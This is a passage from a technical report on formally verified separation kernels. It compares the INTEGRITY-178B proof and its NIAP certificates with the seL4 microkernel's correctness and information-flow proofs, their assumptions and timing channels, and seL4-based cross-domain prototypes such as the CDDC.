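ACL2 makes this awkward because it is a functional language, in which a program calculates new values instead of changing stored ones. The team wrote macros that let the model look like C and then expand into ordinary ACL2. Richards gives the example of a function that removes an element from a circular list in which each element links to the next and previous ones. The C statement `PrevInList->next = NextInList;` becomes `((PrevInList -> next) @= NextInList)` in the model. ACL2 has no loops, so the team replaced them with recursive functions. It also accepts a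 function only with a proof that it terminates, so the team had to write out some of the kernel's recursion level by level.

The model stores memory as nested records, much like folders and files, and represents a C pointer as a path such as State.Struct1.Value2. The AAMP7G team had modeled memory as one long sequence of addresses, but Richards's team chose records so that the same proof would apply to different boards. This choice appears to make the model less realistic. In C, a write past the end of an array can overwrite whatever is next to it in memory. In the model, a write changes only the element at the end of its path, so code review or testing would have to catch this kind of error.

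For each function, the team defined a graph and proved two lemmas. For example, when the kernel removes B from a list of A, B and C, A must link forward to C, C must link back to A, and B's links must be cleared. In the graph for this function, every link in the list and the pointer to its first element may change, and their new values depend only on their old values and the function's two arguments.

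- The "Workhorse" lemma considers two states that agree on everything the graph lists as an influence but may differ elsewhere, for instance in another partition's secrets. After the removal, the links agree again, so nothing outside the graph influenced them.
- The "ClearP" lemma takes the states before and after the removal and blanks out everything that the graph says may change. The remainders are identical, so the function altered nothing else.

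GWVr2 for that function then follows easily. Both lemmas assume that the function's stated preconditions hold, in this case that B is in the list. The graph of a function that calls other functions must include all their flows, so the dependencies accumulate from the smallest functions up to a complete step of the kernel.

### Where the model stops

One step of the model is one pass through the kernel's scheduling loop. The proof assumes that the machine starts in a secure state, and the developers justified this assumption with separate evidence.

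The model handles interrupts at the end of each step. An unspecified function, called an oracle, gives the number of interrupts that have arrived, and another gives their types, so the proof covers every combination. Real interrupts can arrive in the middle of a step, so a reviewer has to accept that postponing them to the end of the step in the model makes no difference.

The model represents the programs inside the partitions in a similar way. Nobody can know in advance what they will do, so it lets them make any number of system calls of any kind. It omits their direct reads and writes to memory. The theorem assumes that the processor's memory protection confines these.

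The largest omission is the layer of C and assembly code that adapts the kernel to a particular processor and board. For each function in this layer, the model contains only its name, its inputs and the properties the proof needs from it. Reviewers examined the code itself by hand. NIAP supplied a list of characteristics that tend to make code correct and understandable, such as the absence of pointer arithmetic, and the reviewers documented how every function met each one. They also checked that the code had the properties assumed in the model.

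Kleidermacher made a stronger claim to Schnakenburg, saying the proof meant that "every line of kernel code has been mathematically analyzed." This is false of the kernel as a whole, because NIAP counts the hardware-dependent components as part of the operating system and Richards reports only a manual review of them. The claim is generous even for the hardware-independent part. The team modelled that code and defined a graph for every function, but ACL2 reasoned about the model, and people judged whether the model matched the C code.

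He also told Schnakenburg that the formal methods, testing and design together allowed the company to say "There are no defects in there". The theorem gives that claim little support, because it concerns only which data can influence which other data. A faulty version of the list function that removed C instead of B would still satisfy both lemmas, because it would change only links and depend only on links and arguments.

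### The certificates of 2008 and 2011

The laboratory SAIC completed its evaluation of INTEGRITY-178B in April 2008, and the NSA finished its own attacks on the kernel in August. The certificate, issued on 1 September, applies to one version of the software on one board (NIAP, *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel*, 2008). A newer version went through the same process (NIAP, *Validation Report Green Hills Software IN-ICR750-0402-GH01_Rel INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel*, 2011).

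| | 2008 certificate | 2011 certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 1 September 2008 | 31 January 2011 |
| Kernel version | IN-ICR750-0101-GH01_Rel | IN-ICR750-0402-GH01_Rel |
| Board | Compact PCI card CPN 944-2021-021 | Same card |
| Processor | PowerPC 750CXe | Same processor |
| Device drivers in privileged mode | None | None |
| Other devices on the PCI bus | No security dependency | Owner may have to trust some of them |
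| Level 2 cache | Not mentioned | Off, and not evaluated |

A guard receives and sends messages, so it needs network hardware and the drivers for that hardware. The evaluated kernel had no drivers. An owner could put a driver inside a partition, where the kernel confines it, or add a restricted driver that runs partly with the kernel's privileges, under the plan for maintaining the rating.

NIAP's view of the PCI bus, which connects the card to other devices, changed between the two evaluations. In 2008 it reported that the kernel drew power from the bus and had no security dependency on anything attached to it. By 2011 it had concluded that the owner might have to trust some attached devices because of how the PCI hardware worked. It added that a partition with access to certain device registers might also need to be trusted. The card had the same part number in both years, so the later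 warning looks like a correction to the earlier analysis. If so, the 2008 evaluation missed a dependency on the hardware, which the proof did not cover.

Green Hills left the level 2 cache off to prevent its use as a covert channel. NIAP expected that customers might turn it on for speed and warned that this could have "serious implications" for security.

NIAP found that the kernel could eliminate most covert channels and slow the rest below any desired rate, with some loss of performance. The manual did not explain what leakage rate each setting would produce. Most of that information was in Green Hills's covert-channel analysis, which customers did not normally receive. A buyer who needed to keep leakage below a specific number of bits per second had to do further analysis, with help from Green Hills under contract.

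Green Hills's own tests were unusually thorough, exercising every instruction and every branch in the code. SAIC reran them all and examined their source code, but wrote only a few new ones, mostly to check the configuration tools. The SKPP contained so many new requirements that the evaluators had to invent much of the method for judging them.

The certificates state an assurance level that the validation reports do not support. NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011) gives the level as "EAL 6+, High Robustness", but both validation reports state that the product "doesn't technically satisfy any evaluation assurance level". The 2011 report lists 17 assurance requirements from the Common Criteria and 19 written for the profile, and the standard has no rule for assigning a level to such a mixture.

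The profile's writers started with the EAL6 requirements and added some from EAL7 and some of their own. They dropped an early claim to EAL6+ because the NSA had never approved an analysis to support it. When the label reappeared on the product, they asked NIAP why. NIAP replied in December 2008 that the product's documents covered "the intent of all EAL6 and some EAL7 requirements". Levin and colleagues were not satisfied, since NIAP had not explained how it judged intent. Kleidermacher called the profile's requirements "just about EAL7". Some of the evidence for INTEGRITY-178B went beyond EAL6, such as testing down to the source code. Still, the accurate description is "high robustness under the SKPP", which "EAL6+" only approximates.

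Green Hills advertised both certificates with claims that went well beyond their scope. Green Hills Software (2008) promised control systems "that cannot be hacked", but NIAP's report disclaims any endorsement or warranty. Green Hills Software (2011) announced the second certificate under a headline about networking and file-system support. The certificate covers the kernel that NIAP evaluated, which has no file system. The new features were optional layers on top of that kernel.

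### Why the NSA withdrew the profile

NSA reported in its withdrawal notice that supporting existing evaluations had revealed "difficulties in the areas of assurance maintenance, scalability, cost and complexity". These arose when it applied the profile to "complex commodity platforms", meaning ordinary mass-market computers. The agency based the decision on research by its vulnerability analysts, and the supporting documents include "Separation Kernels on Commodity Workstations".

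The notice is undated. Avionics International's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020) gives the year as 2011, but the month is uncertain. That year fits the surrounding events. In December 2010 Levin and colleagues were still proposing corrections for a future edition, and on 31 January 2011 NIAP issued a certificate under the profile.

The high-robustness evaluation of INTEGRITY-178B includes the hardware, so each new board reopens part of the work. Kleidermacher told Schnakenburg that the first certification, which had cost millions of dollars, was about 99 percent of the effort, and that many "delta certifications" for other boards would follow, though the company might not announce them all. The public record of the 2008 certificate, in sec-certs' *Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel*, shows one such addition, in July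 2009, for a processor card of the F-35. An avionics card may stay in production unchanged for years. But a commodity workstation contains many more devices, each with its own internal software, and manufacturers replace models often, so an evaluation tied to one exact configuration would be out of date almost at once.

Markus Jastroch of SYSGO, a German competitor with its own separation kernel, gave a somewhat different reason. He told Avionics International that NIAP considered protection profiles inadequate at EAL5 and above because of the role a system's environment plays at those levels. Neither explanation involves a flaw in the proofs. The NSA's reasons concern the expense of keeping evidence current as the hardware changes, and a proof that excludes the hardware-dependent code does little to lower that expense.

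The EU-funded certMILS project tried to fill the gap with a draft profile that had a common base and optional modules, including three for different ways of sharing processor time. The project presented the draft to the Common Criteria Users Forum in 2018 and invited comments from vendors, laboratories and certification bodies. Schulz, Hohenegger and colleagues write in *Report on PP interoperability* that twelve people completed its questionnaire. They generally agreed that a new profile was needed, but the assurance levels they wanted ranged from EAL3 to EAL7. Some raised problems that also affected INTEGRITY-178B, such as direct memory access and caches shared between partitions. The profile was still a draft in December 2018, and it is unclear whether any certification body has since adopted it.

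### Raise the Bar

US policy for cross-domain products now centres on Raise the Bar, a programme of requirements overseen by the NSA. Green Hills Software dates the requirements to 2018 and attributes them to the National Cross Domain Strategy Management Office, which is now part of the NSA. The company says they are stricter than the security controls the government already required for national security systems. Unlike the SKPP, they apply to the complete cross-domain product, including its guard.

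The NSA does not appear to publish the detailed requirements. People in the industry usually describe three main ones: each message must pass through redundant, independently built filters with no path around them; hardware must enforce one-way flow; and a laboratory must assess the product before the government lists it as approved. Without the official text, outsiders cannot check how closely these descriptions match the rules or what exceptions exist.

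If the descriptions are right, the programme uses redundant filters in case components still contain mistakes, whereas a proof is meant to remove mistakes from a component. The two can work together. For example, a theorem about a separation kernel could support the claim that no message can bypass the filters, provided that the configuration is right and the processor behaves as assumed.

Green Hills Software reports that INTEGRITY-178 tuMP, a later multicore relative of the certified kernel, appears on the government's list of approved systems as the operating system in TCTS II, a Collins Aerospace product. The company also lists EAL6+ among tuMP's certifications, although the 2008 and 2011 certificates name specific versions of INTEGRITY-178B on a PowerPC 750CXe.

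The SKPP required a formal model and proof. No public document establishes whether Raise the Bar requires a proof, gives credit for one or merely accepts one as evidence. Green Hills lists a "formal model and proof" among the documents it produces for security customers, along with a covert-channel analysis and a vulnerability analysis for the particular platform. The company could therefore have submitted the proof for TCTS II, but it does not claim that the assessors asked for one or that the proof affected their decision.

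## What is proved about the seL4 microkernel, and what is assumed

In the evaluation of INTEGRITY-178B, people had to judge whether the model in the proof matched the kernel's C code, whereas the developers of seL4 used a theorem prover to check this. A microkernel contains only the few services that need full control of the processor, and leaves drivers, file systems and networking to ordinary programs. A group at the University of New South Wales and the Australian research institute NICTA designed seL4, which has roughly 10,000 lines of code, to be verified. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) published what they believed was the first proof that the code of a complete general-purpose kernel follows its specification. Later proofs showed that the specification has certain security properties and that the compiled binary matches the C code.

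Programs on seL4 can create threads, allocate memory and exchange messages while the system runs. Traditional separation kernels offer almost none of these services after startup. An engineer can configure seL4 to act as a separation kernel, and the information-flow theorem applies only to that configuration.

### Capabilities

A capability is a token that combines a reference to one object, such as a page of memory, with rights to use it, such as reading or writing. The kernel stores all capabilities in its own memory, so programs cannot forge them. A program can refer to a capability only by its slot, and the kernel rejects the request if that slot doesn't contain the right one. When the machine starts, the first program holds capabilities to everything the kernel doesn't reserve, and it passes subsets of them to other programs. Heiser (2025), in *The seL4 Microkernel*, contrasts this with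 Linux, where a downloaded program normally gets access to all the files of the user who runs it. On seL4, the user could give that program only one file to read and another to write. A program's capabilities mostly determine what it can reach, which makes a security policy easier to state for a proof.

### From the specification to the C code

The abstract specification defines what each system call does and how a program must encode its arguments, but not how the kernel does the work. In 2013 it was 4,970 lines long, written in the language of the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL. The executable specification, one level below, adds the data structures and algorithms.

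*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team produced the executable specification. They wrote a prototype in Haskell, tested programs against it on a simulator, and used a tool to translate it into Isabelle. They then rewrote the kernel by hand in C, because Haskell's support code was much bigger than the kernel and unsuitable for real-time work. The proof connects the Isabelle version to the C code and leaves out the Haskell, so a mistake in the translation tool would not undermine the result.

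Andronick, Klein and Murray (2012), in *Formal System Verification for Trustworthy Embedded Systems*, state the result as two theorems: the executable specification refines the abstract one, and the C code refines the executable one. It follows that the C code refines the abstract specification. In symbols, for any starting state s and any sequence of events e,

execution(C, s, e) ⊆ execution(A, s, e)

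where A is the abstract specification, C is the code, and execution gives the set of states that can result.

C has no official mathematical meaning, so the team used only a well-defined part of the language and wrote a parser that gives each statement a meaning in Isabelle. About 80 percent of the properties in the design proof concerned invariants, which are facts that must stay true whatever the kernel does. For instance, a queue of waiting threads may be a chain of records, each pointing to the next and the previous. The proof must show that the queue functions keep the chain intact and that no other pointer operation in the kernel damages it.

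This result is stronger than the one for INTEGRITY-178B. A list function that removed the wrong element could satisfy that kernel's lemmas but would fail the seL4 proof, because the seL4 specification determines which element the function must remove. The seL4 proof also rules out writes past the end of an array, which the INTEGRITY-178B model could not represent.

### From the C code to the binary

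The processor runs the compiler's output. The seL4 developers use GCC, a large compiler that has bugs of its own and could in principle contain a deliberate back door. They do not try to verify GCC. They check the binary it produces, a method called translation validation. Heiser describes the steps:

1. A formal model of the processor's instructions gives the binary a meaning in a second theorem prover, HOL4. A disassembler written in HOL4 turns the binary into a graph of its control flow, with a proof that the graph is faithful.
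2. Isabelle turns the C program into the same kind of graph, also with a proof. It starts from the same formal version of the C code that the correctness proof used.
3. Compilers rearrange code to make it faster, so the tool applies similar rearrangements to the C graph.
4. The tool splits the two graphs into small pieces and passes them to SMT solvers, which are programs that search automatically for a proof or a counterexample. If a solver can prove that each pair of pieces matches, the binary does what the C code does.

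For example, a compiler may replace "multiply x by 2" with "shift the bits of x one place to the left". If x is a 32-bit number, the solver has to show that the two operations give the same result for all 2³² values, which it can do by reasoning about the bits without trying every value.

No method can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent, so the tool may fail to verify a correct binary. Such a failure would take up engineers' time but would not produce a false theorem. The check also covers a weak point in the earlier step, because the graphs would not match if GCC and the Isabelle parser interpreted a C statement differently. However, the final link depends on the SMT solvers, which the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* rates below Isabelle for assurance.

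### The integrity theorem

A kernel can follow its specification and still leak information. seL4's original scheduler did so through its choice of what to run next, according to *Verified information flow security*, a project page from Trustworthy Systems, the group that built seL4. The scheduler's designers had never meant it to enforce isolation, so the correctness proof could not reveal the leak.

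Sewell, Winwood and colleagues proved the first security properties of seL4, integrity and authority confinement, in *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (2011). Their running example was a cross-domain access system, a device that switches one terminal between networks of different classification. Integrity means that when a program runs, including during its system calls, nothing changes except what its capabilities authorise it to change. Authority confinement means that no program can end up with more authority than the policy gives it. It is needed because programs on seL4 can pass capabilities to each other. Both proofs use the abstract specification, and refinement carries the results to the C code.

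### The information-flow theorem

Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4*, added a theorem about what programs can learn. It concerns partitions, each of which may hold many programs, and a policy that lists which partitions may send to which. To prove it, the team showed that every step of the machine meets one condition. Take any partition p and any two reachable states s and t. Suppose that:

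- s and t agree on everything p can learn directly, from memory or from the kernel's replies;
- s and t agree on the scheduler's data, so the same partition is running in both; and
- if the policy lets the running partition send to p, s and t also agree on everything the running partition can learn directly.

Then s and t still agree on everything p can learn directly after the step. This one-step property is close to the GWV property of the AAMP7G. Murray and colleagues had shown that the one-step property is equivalent to a form of intransitive noninterference in which, over any number of steps, only the scheduler and the partitions that the policy allows to influence p, directly or through others, can affect what p learns.

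The theorem allows every partition to know the schedule, so each can work out how many turns the others have had. What the others did during those turns must stay hidden.

If a specification leaves a choice to the kernel, the kernel can break noninterference by choosing according to secret data, as the number guard did when it blocked valid numbers according to a secret bit. Murray and colleagues therefore chose a definition of noninterference that forbids any open choice whose outcome a program could notice, and they had to remove such choices from the abstract specification. In several places the C code made a visible choice using data in the kernel's memory that the specification did not mention, and each was a possible covert channel. The team added the missing detail to the specification and repaired the earlier proofs to match.

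### Setting up two partitions

Murray and colleagues describe a system in which Sender may pass data to Receiver, but Receiver may send nothing back. Sender owns a page of memory that it can read and write, and Receiver can only read it. Sender can also signal Receiver through an asynchronous endpoint, a kernel object that never makes a sender wait. The theorem applies only if the first program sets up the rest of the system as follows.

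| Requirement | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Receiver has no right to write to Sender's page | Receiver could write an answer there |
| The two do not share a synchronous endpoint, on which a sender waits for the receiver | Sender could learn when Receiver was ready |
| Each partition has fixed time slices in a fixed order | Receiver could signal by staying busy or going idle |
| Every interrupt except the timer is off | One partition's interrupts could reveal something to another |
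| A spare copy of each capability that crosses between partitions sits where neither partition can delete it | Deleting a capability could send a signal |
| No device has direct memory access, and the partitions share no outside device | Data could move without the kernel's involvement |
| The first program destroys itself when it finishes | A program with complete authority would still be running |

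The problem with deletion surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The kernel destroys an object when the last capability to it is deleted. Suppose Sender and Receiver each start with a capability to the same object. When Sender deletes its capability, the kernel destroys the object only if Receiver has already deleted its own, and Sender may be able to see the difference. Receiver could therefore send Sender one bit by keeping or deleting its capability. A spare copy of the capability prevents this because neither partition ever deletes the last one, but it also means that the partitions can never remove a channel once the system is running.

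With interrupts off, a driver has to poll its device for events. As with a data diode, one-way communication also prevents Receiver from confirming that it has read the page, so Sender may overwrite unread data.

The theorem applies only if the capabilities that the programs hold match a written access policy. It would not apply if an engineer mistakenly gave Receiver write access where the policy specified read-only access. If the policy contained the same mistake, the theorem would apply, but the policy would allow data to flow both ways.

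A transfer system would need a third partition for the guard, and the theorem would again not cover what the guard releases. Andronick, Klein and Murray planned for this with a scheme that combines the kernel's theorems with a separate proof about each trusted component, so that nobody has to verify the untrusted programs. One partition can contain a complete copy of Linux adapted to run on seL4.

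### Size of the code and the proofs

Murray and colleagues verified a kernel with 8,830 lines of C. Proving that it followed its specification had taken about 25 person-years. Heiser puts the 2009 proof at 200,000 lines, more than twenty for each line of C.

The security proofs took much less work. Murray and colleagues report 10 person-months for integrity and authority confinement, and about 51 for information flow, over 21 months. Of those 51, the new scheduler took about 2, removing open choices from the specification took 23, and the information-flow proof itself, which has 27,756 lines, took 26. They estimate that working directly on the C code would have taken about ten times as much effort.

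The proofs have kept growing as developers changed the kernel and adapted it to more processors. Klein and colleagues counted 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications in 2014. The seL4 Foundation's *Fact Sheet* now gives 1.3 million lines of proof. Developers may change the main version of the verified code only if the existing proofs still work or someone updates them.

### Processors and versions

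A user who chooses seL4 does not automatically get all of these proofs. The table follows the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* as of May 2026.

| Version | C code follows specification | Integrity | Information flow | Binary follows C code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, on the Sabre Lite board | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm with support for virtual machines | Yes | No | No | No |
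| 64-bit Arm with support for virtual machines | Yes | In progress | In progress | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes, except an optimised message route | Yes | Yes | Sources differ |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes, without that route | No | No | No |
| Mixed-criticality, on 32-bit Arm and RISC-V | In progress | No | No | No |

Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists a proof of the compiled code for RISC-V, an open processor design, but the seL4 Foundation lists that proof only for the Sabre Lite. The mixed-criticality version of seL4 can guarantee processor time to an important program that shares the machine with less trusted ones. Its developers have finished the proof down to the executable specification and are extending it to the C code.

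None of the listed configurations covers the multicore kernel, in which several processor cores run one copy of seL4. That kernel also lacks support for the fixed partition schedule that the information-flow theorem needs. According to the seL4 Foundation's 2024 slides, *seL4 verification*, the project plans to run a separate copy of the kernel on each core and verify that arrangement. Formal work on it has only begun.

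An engineer who wants the complete chain of proofs from security properties to binary is therefore limited to one 32-bit processor core without hardware support for virtual machines. Most new cross-domain products would presumably use faster hardware, so their designers would have to give up some of the proofs.

### Testing the assumptions

The foundation's list of assumptions is short enough to go through, and some entries carry much more risk than others.

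The proofs assume that the processor behaves as the formal model predicts. This assumption has failed for modern processors in general. Meltdown and Spectre, flaws made public in 2018, let programs work out the contents of memory they had no permission to read. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 releases* lists defences against both on x86 in version 9.0.0. The x86 version has no information-flow proof for the attacks to contradict, but they show that real hardware can reveal data that is inaccessible in the model. Murray and colleagues give a simpler example, in which someone moves seL4 to a processor with extra registers and forgets to clear them when switching partitions. One partition could leave data in them for the next, and the proof might still succeed because its model doesn't contain those registers.

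About 340 lines of the Arm version are assembly code, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel. People reviewed this code by hand. It includes the instructions that manage the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which caches recent lookups of which memory each program may use. If the kernel withdrew a partition's access to a page but failed to clear the cached entry, the partition could keep using the page. A doctoral thesis, *Low-Level Program Verification under Cached Address Translation*, notes that all the major verified kernels assume correct TLB management. Including the TLB in the model would complicate every proof about the code, because even reading memory would then change the state of the machine.

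The boot code, about 1,200 lines, must bring the kernel into the state where the proofs begin. The team once verified an earlier version against a detailed specification, but the current proofs leave the boot code out. Another program must then distribute the capabilities. On the Sabre Lite, the team has verified a program that does this from a written description. Microkit, the toolkit that Heiser recommends for building systems on seL4, generates such a description from a file in which the engineer lists the programs and the channels between them. In January 2025, Microkit's proofs were incomplete and concerned an older version of the toolkit.

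The proof also relies partly on human judgement in how it handles the kernel's own memory accesses. It assumes that memory behaves normally while the kernel runs. The team proved a list of conditions meant to guarantee this, but Isabelle cannot check that the list is complete.

The assumption about direct memory access is probably the hardest for a cross-domain system to meet, because fast network cards normally use such access. A driver tells the card where in memory to put an incoming message, and a malicious driver could give it an address inside the kernel. The seL4 Foundation says engineers must verify the drivers of such devices for the proof to hold. Many computers have a unit called an IOMMU that limits which memory each device can reach, and Murray and colleagues hoped in 2013 that it would relax the restriction on direct memory access. As of May 2026, no verified configuration covered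 an IOMMU. A designer can choose slower devices that don't use direct memory access, verify the drivers, or rely on an IOMMU that the proof doesn't cover.

The assumption that Isabelle checks proofs correctly is much safer. Only a small core of the prover has to be right, people have used it for other proofs for decades, and a separate program can recheck its output. It is harder to be sure that the specification means what its readers think it means. The integrity and information-flow proofs help, since their statements are shorter and easier to understand than the specification of the whole kernel.

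### Defects outside the proofs

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no failure of functional correctness in the verified code since 2009, and no failure of integrity since that proof was completed. The claim comes from the project itself, but anyone can rerun the open-source proofs. The foundation also cites other researchers' tests of CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof. Their automatic tests had found wrong-code errors in every other compiler they tried. As of early 2011, after about six years of processor time testing CompCert, they had found none in its development version.

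Developers have found defects in unverified versions of seL4, including the multicore kernel and the x86 support for virtual machines. In versions 12.0.0 and 12.1.0, a serious defect on multicore Arm systems with virtual machines let a program with access to an unassigned virtual processor crash the entire system. The foundation has also found small defects in the verified configurations, in every kind of code the proofs leave out. It names the boot code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. This is good evidence that the proofs work, because the same developers wrote the verified and unverified parts, and the known errors are all in the unverified ones. Assessors should therefore expect errors in the unverified parts and direct tests and reviews at them.

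### Timing channels

The information-flow theorem covers data that one partition leaves where another can read it. It doesn't cover how long operations take, because the model's only clock is a count of timer interrupts. Two executions that leave the same data are identical in the model, even if one takes twice as long.

seL4 has a timing channel that is easy to describe. The kernel turns interrupts off while it handles a system call, so if a partition makes a long call just before its time slice ends, the next partition starts late. Suppose High and Low take turns of 10 milliseconds each. High makes a long call at the end of its turn to send a 1 and makes none to send a 0. Low reads a precise clock when it starts. One bit every 20 milliseconds is 50 bits per second, enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key in about five seconds. Shared caches provide another channel.

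Murray and colleagues list several remedies. The kernel could refuse system calls near the end of a slice, empty the caches at every switch, or give each partition its own part of the cache. Deciding when to start refusing calls requires an upper limit on how long a call can take, and Klein and colleagues describe an automatic analysis of the binary that calculates this limit. These measures slow the system down, so the team left the choice to whoever builds a particular system. They argued that on ordinary processors an owner can reduce the amount of data that leaks through timing channels but cannot eliminate the channels completely.

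Heiser's group has since worked on a systematic approach, which he calls time protection on his blog, microkerneldude. It aims to make the kernel prevent timing leaks as routinely as it prevents unauthorised memory access. In 2020 Heiser, Murray and Klein published a paper on how one might prove this. The work has not yet added a theorem to seL4's proof chain, and in January 2025 Heiser still called timing channels a major unsolved research problem. For now, an owner who fears malicious software on the high side has to measure the timing channels on the actual machine.

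### Comparison with certification requirements

General Dynamics, a US defence contractor that planned to put seL4 in its products, and NICTA jointly argued for such proofs in *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014). They pointed out that EAL7 lets the developer connect the design to the source code informally and does not require verification of the compiler's output. The seL4 proofs cover both, so they recommended that assessors of critical systems demand guarantees down to the binary. They also reported that they were already seeing cross-domain systems built on seL4.

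Potts and colleagues put the cost at $362 per line of code for the correctness proof and $78 for the security proofs. For the kernel's 8,830 lines in 2013, that comes to about $3.9 million. They compare the total of $440 per line with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 for EAL6, but the $1,000 includes designing, writing and certifying the software, whereas the $440 covers only the proofs. They expected a similar verification to cost about $200 per line in future, because the team had needed to develop new techniques for this one.

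The paper also argues that proofs should make recertification cheaper, because engineers can rerun them after each code change to see whether a guarantee has broken. That would make it easier to keep evidence current, which was difficult enough to be one reason the NSA withdrew the SKPP. It would help less when the hardware changes, because each new board needs new evidence for the assumptions about the processor, devices and boot code. In 2024 the project had verified only 18 of its 32 configurations.

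seL4's proofs go further than EAL7 requires in connecting design to code, but the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs & Certification* acknowledges that the Common Criteria also cover testing, vulnerability assessment and support over the product's life. The SKPP went beyond these with its requirements on hardware and covert channels. seL4's proofs assume the hardware is correct and leave out timing, so a vendor would have needed separate evidence to meet many of those requirements.

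*Separation Kernel*, by the research firm Galois, describes the firm's US-funded project to build a separation kernel on seL4, with code-level proofs of properties guided by the SKPP. Galois does not report that anyone evaluated the result.

It is unclear whether any product based on seL4 holds a formal certificate. The seL4 Foundation compares its proofs with the Common Criteria and with the safety standards for cars and aircraft, but names no certified product. To the foundation's knowledge, nobody has yet qualified Isabelle/HOL as a tool for certifying aircraft software.

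## Two cross-domain prototypes built on seL4

Australia's Defence Science and Technology (DST) Group and Data61, the research organisation that succeeded NICTA, built the Cross Domain Desktop Compositor (CDDC), an access system that uses seL4. A US Air Force squadron and its research partners designed vCDS, a transfer system that also uses seL4. seL4's theorems don't cover the trusted code that both systems need outside the kernel. The Australian team proved a separate theorem about a model of that code, and the Air Force team wrote a tool to audit its system's configuration.

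### One screen for several computers

The CDDC lets someone who works on several networks use one monitor, keyboard and mouse. Each network keeps its own computer. DST Group's *Cross Domain Desktop Compositor*, a fact sheet, describes how the device combines their screens:

1. Each computer treats the CDDC as a monitor and sends it video over a display cable.
2. Software on the computer encodes the position and size of each open window in the video itself.
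3. The CDDC reads these positions, cuts out the windows and draws them together on one monitor.
4. It adds a border to each window, in a different colour for each network.

None of the computers has to be trustworthy. Malicious software could draw a false border inside its own window, but the CDDC would still add the real one around it. DST Group relies on the display cable to carry data only from the computers to the CDDC. The picture travels only one way, but an ordinary HDMI cable also has slower lines on which a monitor sends a list of the resolutions it supports. An evaluator would have to check what the CDDC sends on those lines.

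Keyboard and mouse input travels the other way, over a USB cable to each computer. *Proving Confidentiality and Its Preservation Under Compilation for Mixed-Sensitivity Concurrent Programs* (Sison, 2020) describes the rules for routing this input. A bar at the top of the screen shows which computer receives keyboard input. Mouse events go to the computer that owns the topmost window under the pointer, and clicking on another computer's window switches the keyboard to that computer.

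### From a hardware switch to software on seL4

*The Cross Domain Desktop Compositor* (Beaumont, McCarthy and Murray, 2016) describes the early prototype, which "requires no trusted software". It combined commercial parts with small trusted hardware elements. Its designers implemented the input switch on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture.

The later version of the Cross-Domain Desktop Compositor (CDDC) still combines the video on an FPGA, but its input switch is a C program running on seL4 on an Arm Cortex-A9 processor. This adds the processor, the kernel and the switching program to the trusted computing base. Trustworthy Systems described this version as "feature rich". Its owner can configure where input may go, and Computerworld's *Data61 plans to commercialise secure Cross-Domain Desktop Compositor* reports that it offers controlled cut-and-paste between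 networks. The article also quotes the 2016 claim that the CDDC trusts no software, but that claim applies only to the earlier prototype.

The hardware still limits what a software fault can do. A fault in the switch could send a password to the wrong computer, but the switch doesn't handle video, so it has no direct access to the documents on the High computer's screen. Cut-and-paste weakens this protection because it is designed to move data between networks.

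### A proof about the switching program

seL4's information-flow theorem uses a fixed policy, which is not enough for the CDDC because its switch must be able to send to every computer. The same memory may hold a High keystroke at one moment and a Low one the next, and the kernel cannot distinguish between them.

Murray, Sison and Engelhardt (2018), in *COVERN*, developed a logic for proving information-flow security in programs whose components run concurrently and share memory. They used it to verify a model of the CDDC's security-critical software, and believed this was the first machine-checked proof of its kind for a non-trivial program. Sison describes the model's three components:

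- The Input driver takes keyboard and mouse events and puts them in a buffer.
- The Switch reads the buffer, decides whether a click should move the keyboard to another computer, and delivers each event.
- The Overlay driver tells the Switch whether the pointer is over one of the CDDC's own on-screen controls.

The security property compares two runs of the program that start with the same Low data but may have different High data. After every step, the runs must still agree on all Low data that other components or an attacker can read. The classification of a memory location can change, unlike in ordinary noninterference. For example, a keystroke has whichever classification the bar on the screen indicates at the time.

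*Concurrent, Compositional Declassification without Reinventing the Wheel* (Murray, 2018) gives a simplified example with two variables. One records which computer the screen indicates, and the other records where the Switch sends keystrokes.

| Screen indicates | Switch sends to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Correct |
| Low | Low | Correct |
| High | Low | A secret leaks |
| Low | High | No leak, but the keystroke goes to the wrong computer |

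Because the components run concurrently, one could change a variable while another was using it. To prevent this, a component may access either variable only while it holds a lock. The two variables must match when it releases the lock. If the Switch holds the lock and reads Low as its destination, one can therefore prove in the logic that the screen also indicates Low. The keystroke is then Low data, so the Switch may deliver it to the Low computer.

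When the user changes computers, the Switch erases the buffered event and any waiting keypress before it changes the bar. Otherwise, the last letter of a password typed for High could become Low data when the bar changed.

The locks also let the researchers verify one component at a time. Each proof assumes that the other components obey the locks and don't leak, and a general theorem combines the results. Without that theorem, the researchers would have had to consider every possible order of the components' steps.

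### From the model to the device

The model is written in While, a small language with little more than assignments, conditionals, loops and locks. Sison abstracted the model from the C program by hand, and no theorem connects the two.

*Verifying that a compiler preserves concurrent value-dependent information-flow security* (Sison and Murray, 2019) connects a While model to assembly code. An ordinary compiler can preserve a program's results and still break its security. For example, it might make one component run longer when a secret bit is 1. Another component might then write to shared memory first, and the order of the writes would reveal the bit. Sison and Murray built a compiler in Isabelle/HOL and proved that it preserves information-flow security, provided that the program never branches on a secret.

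The compiler translated an earlier, two-component model of the CDDC from about 150 lines of While into about 250 instructions for a generic processor. Sison's thesis later reported the same translation for the three-component model. The resulting assembly code is a model, since the device runs the compiled C program. The proofs also leave out weak memory, the reordering of memory accesses that can affect programs running on several processor cores.

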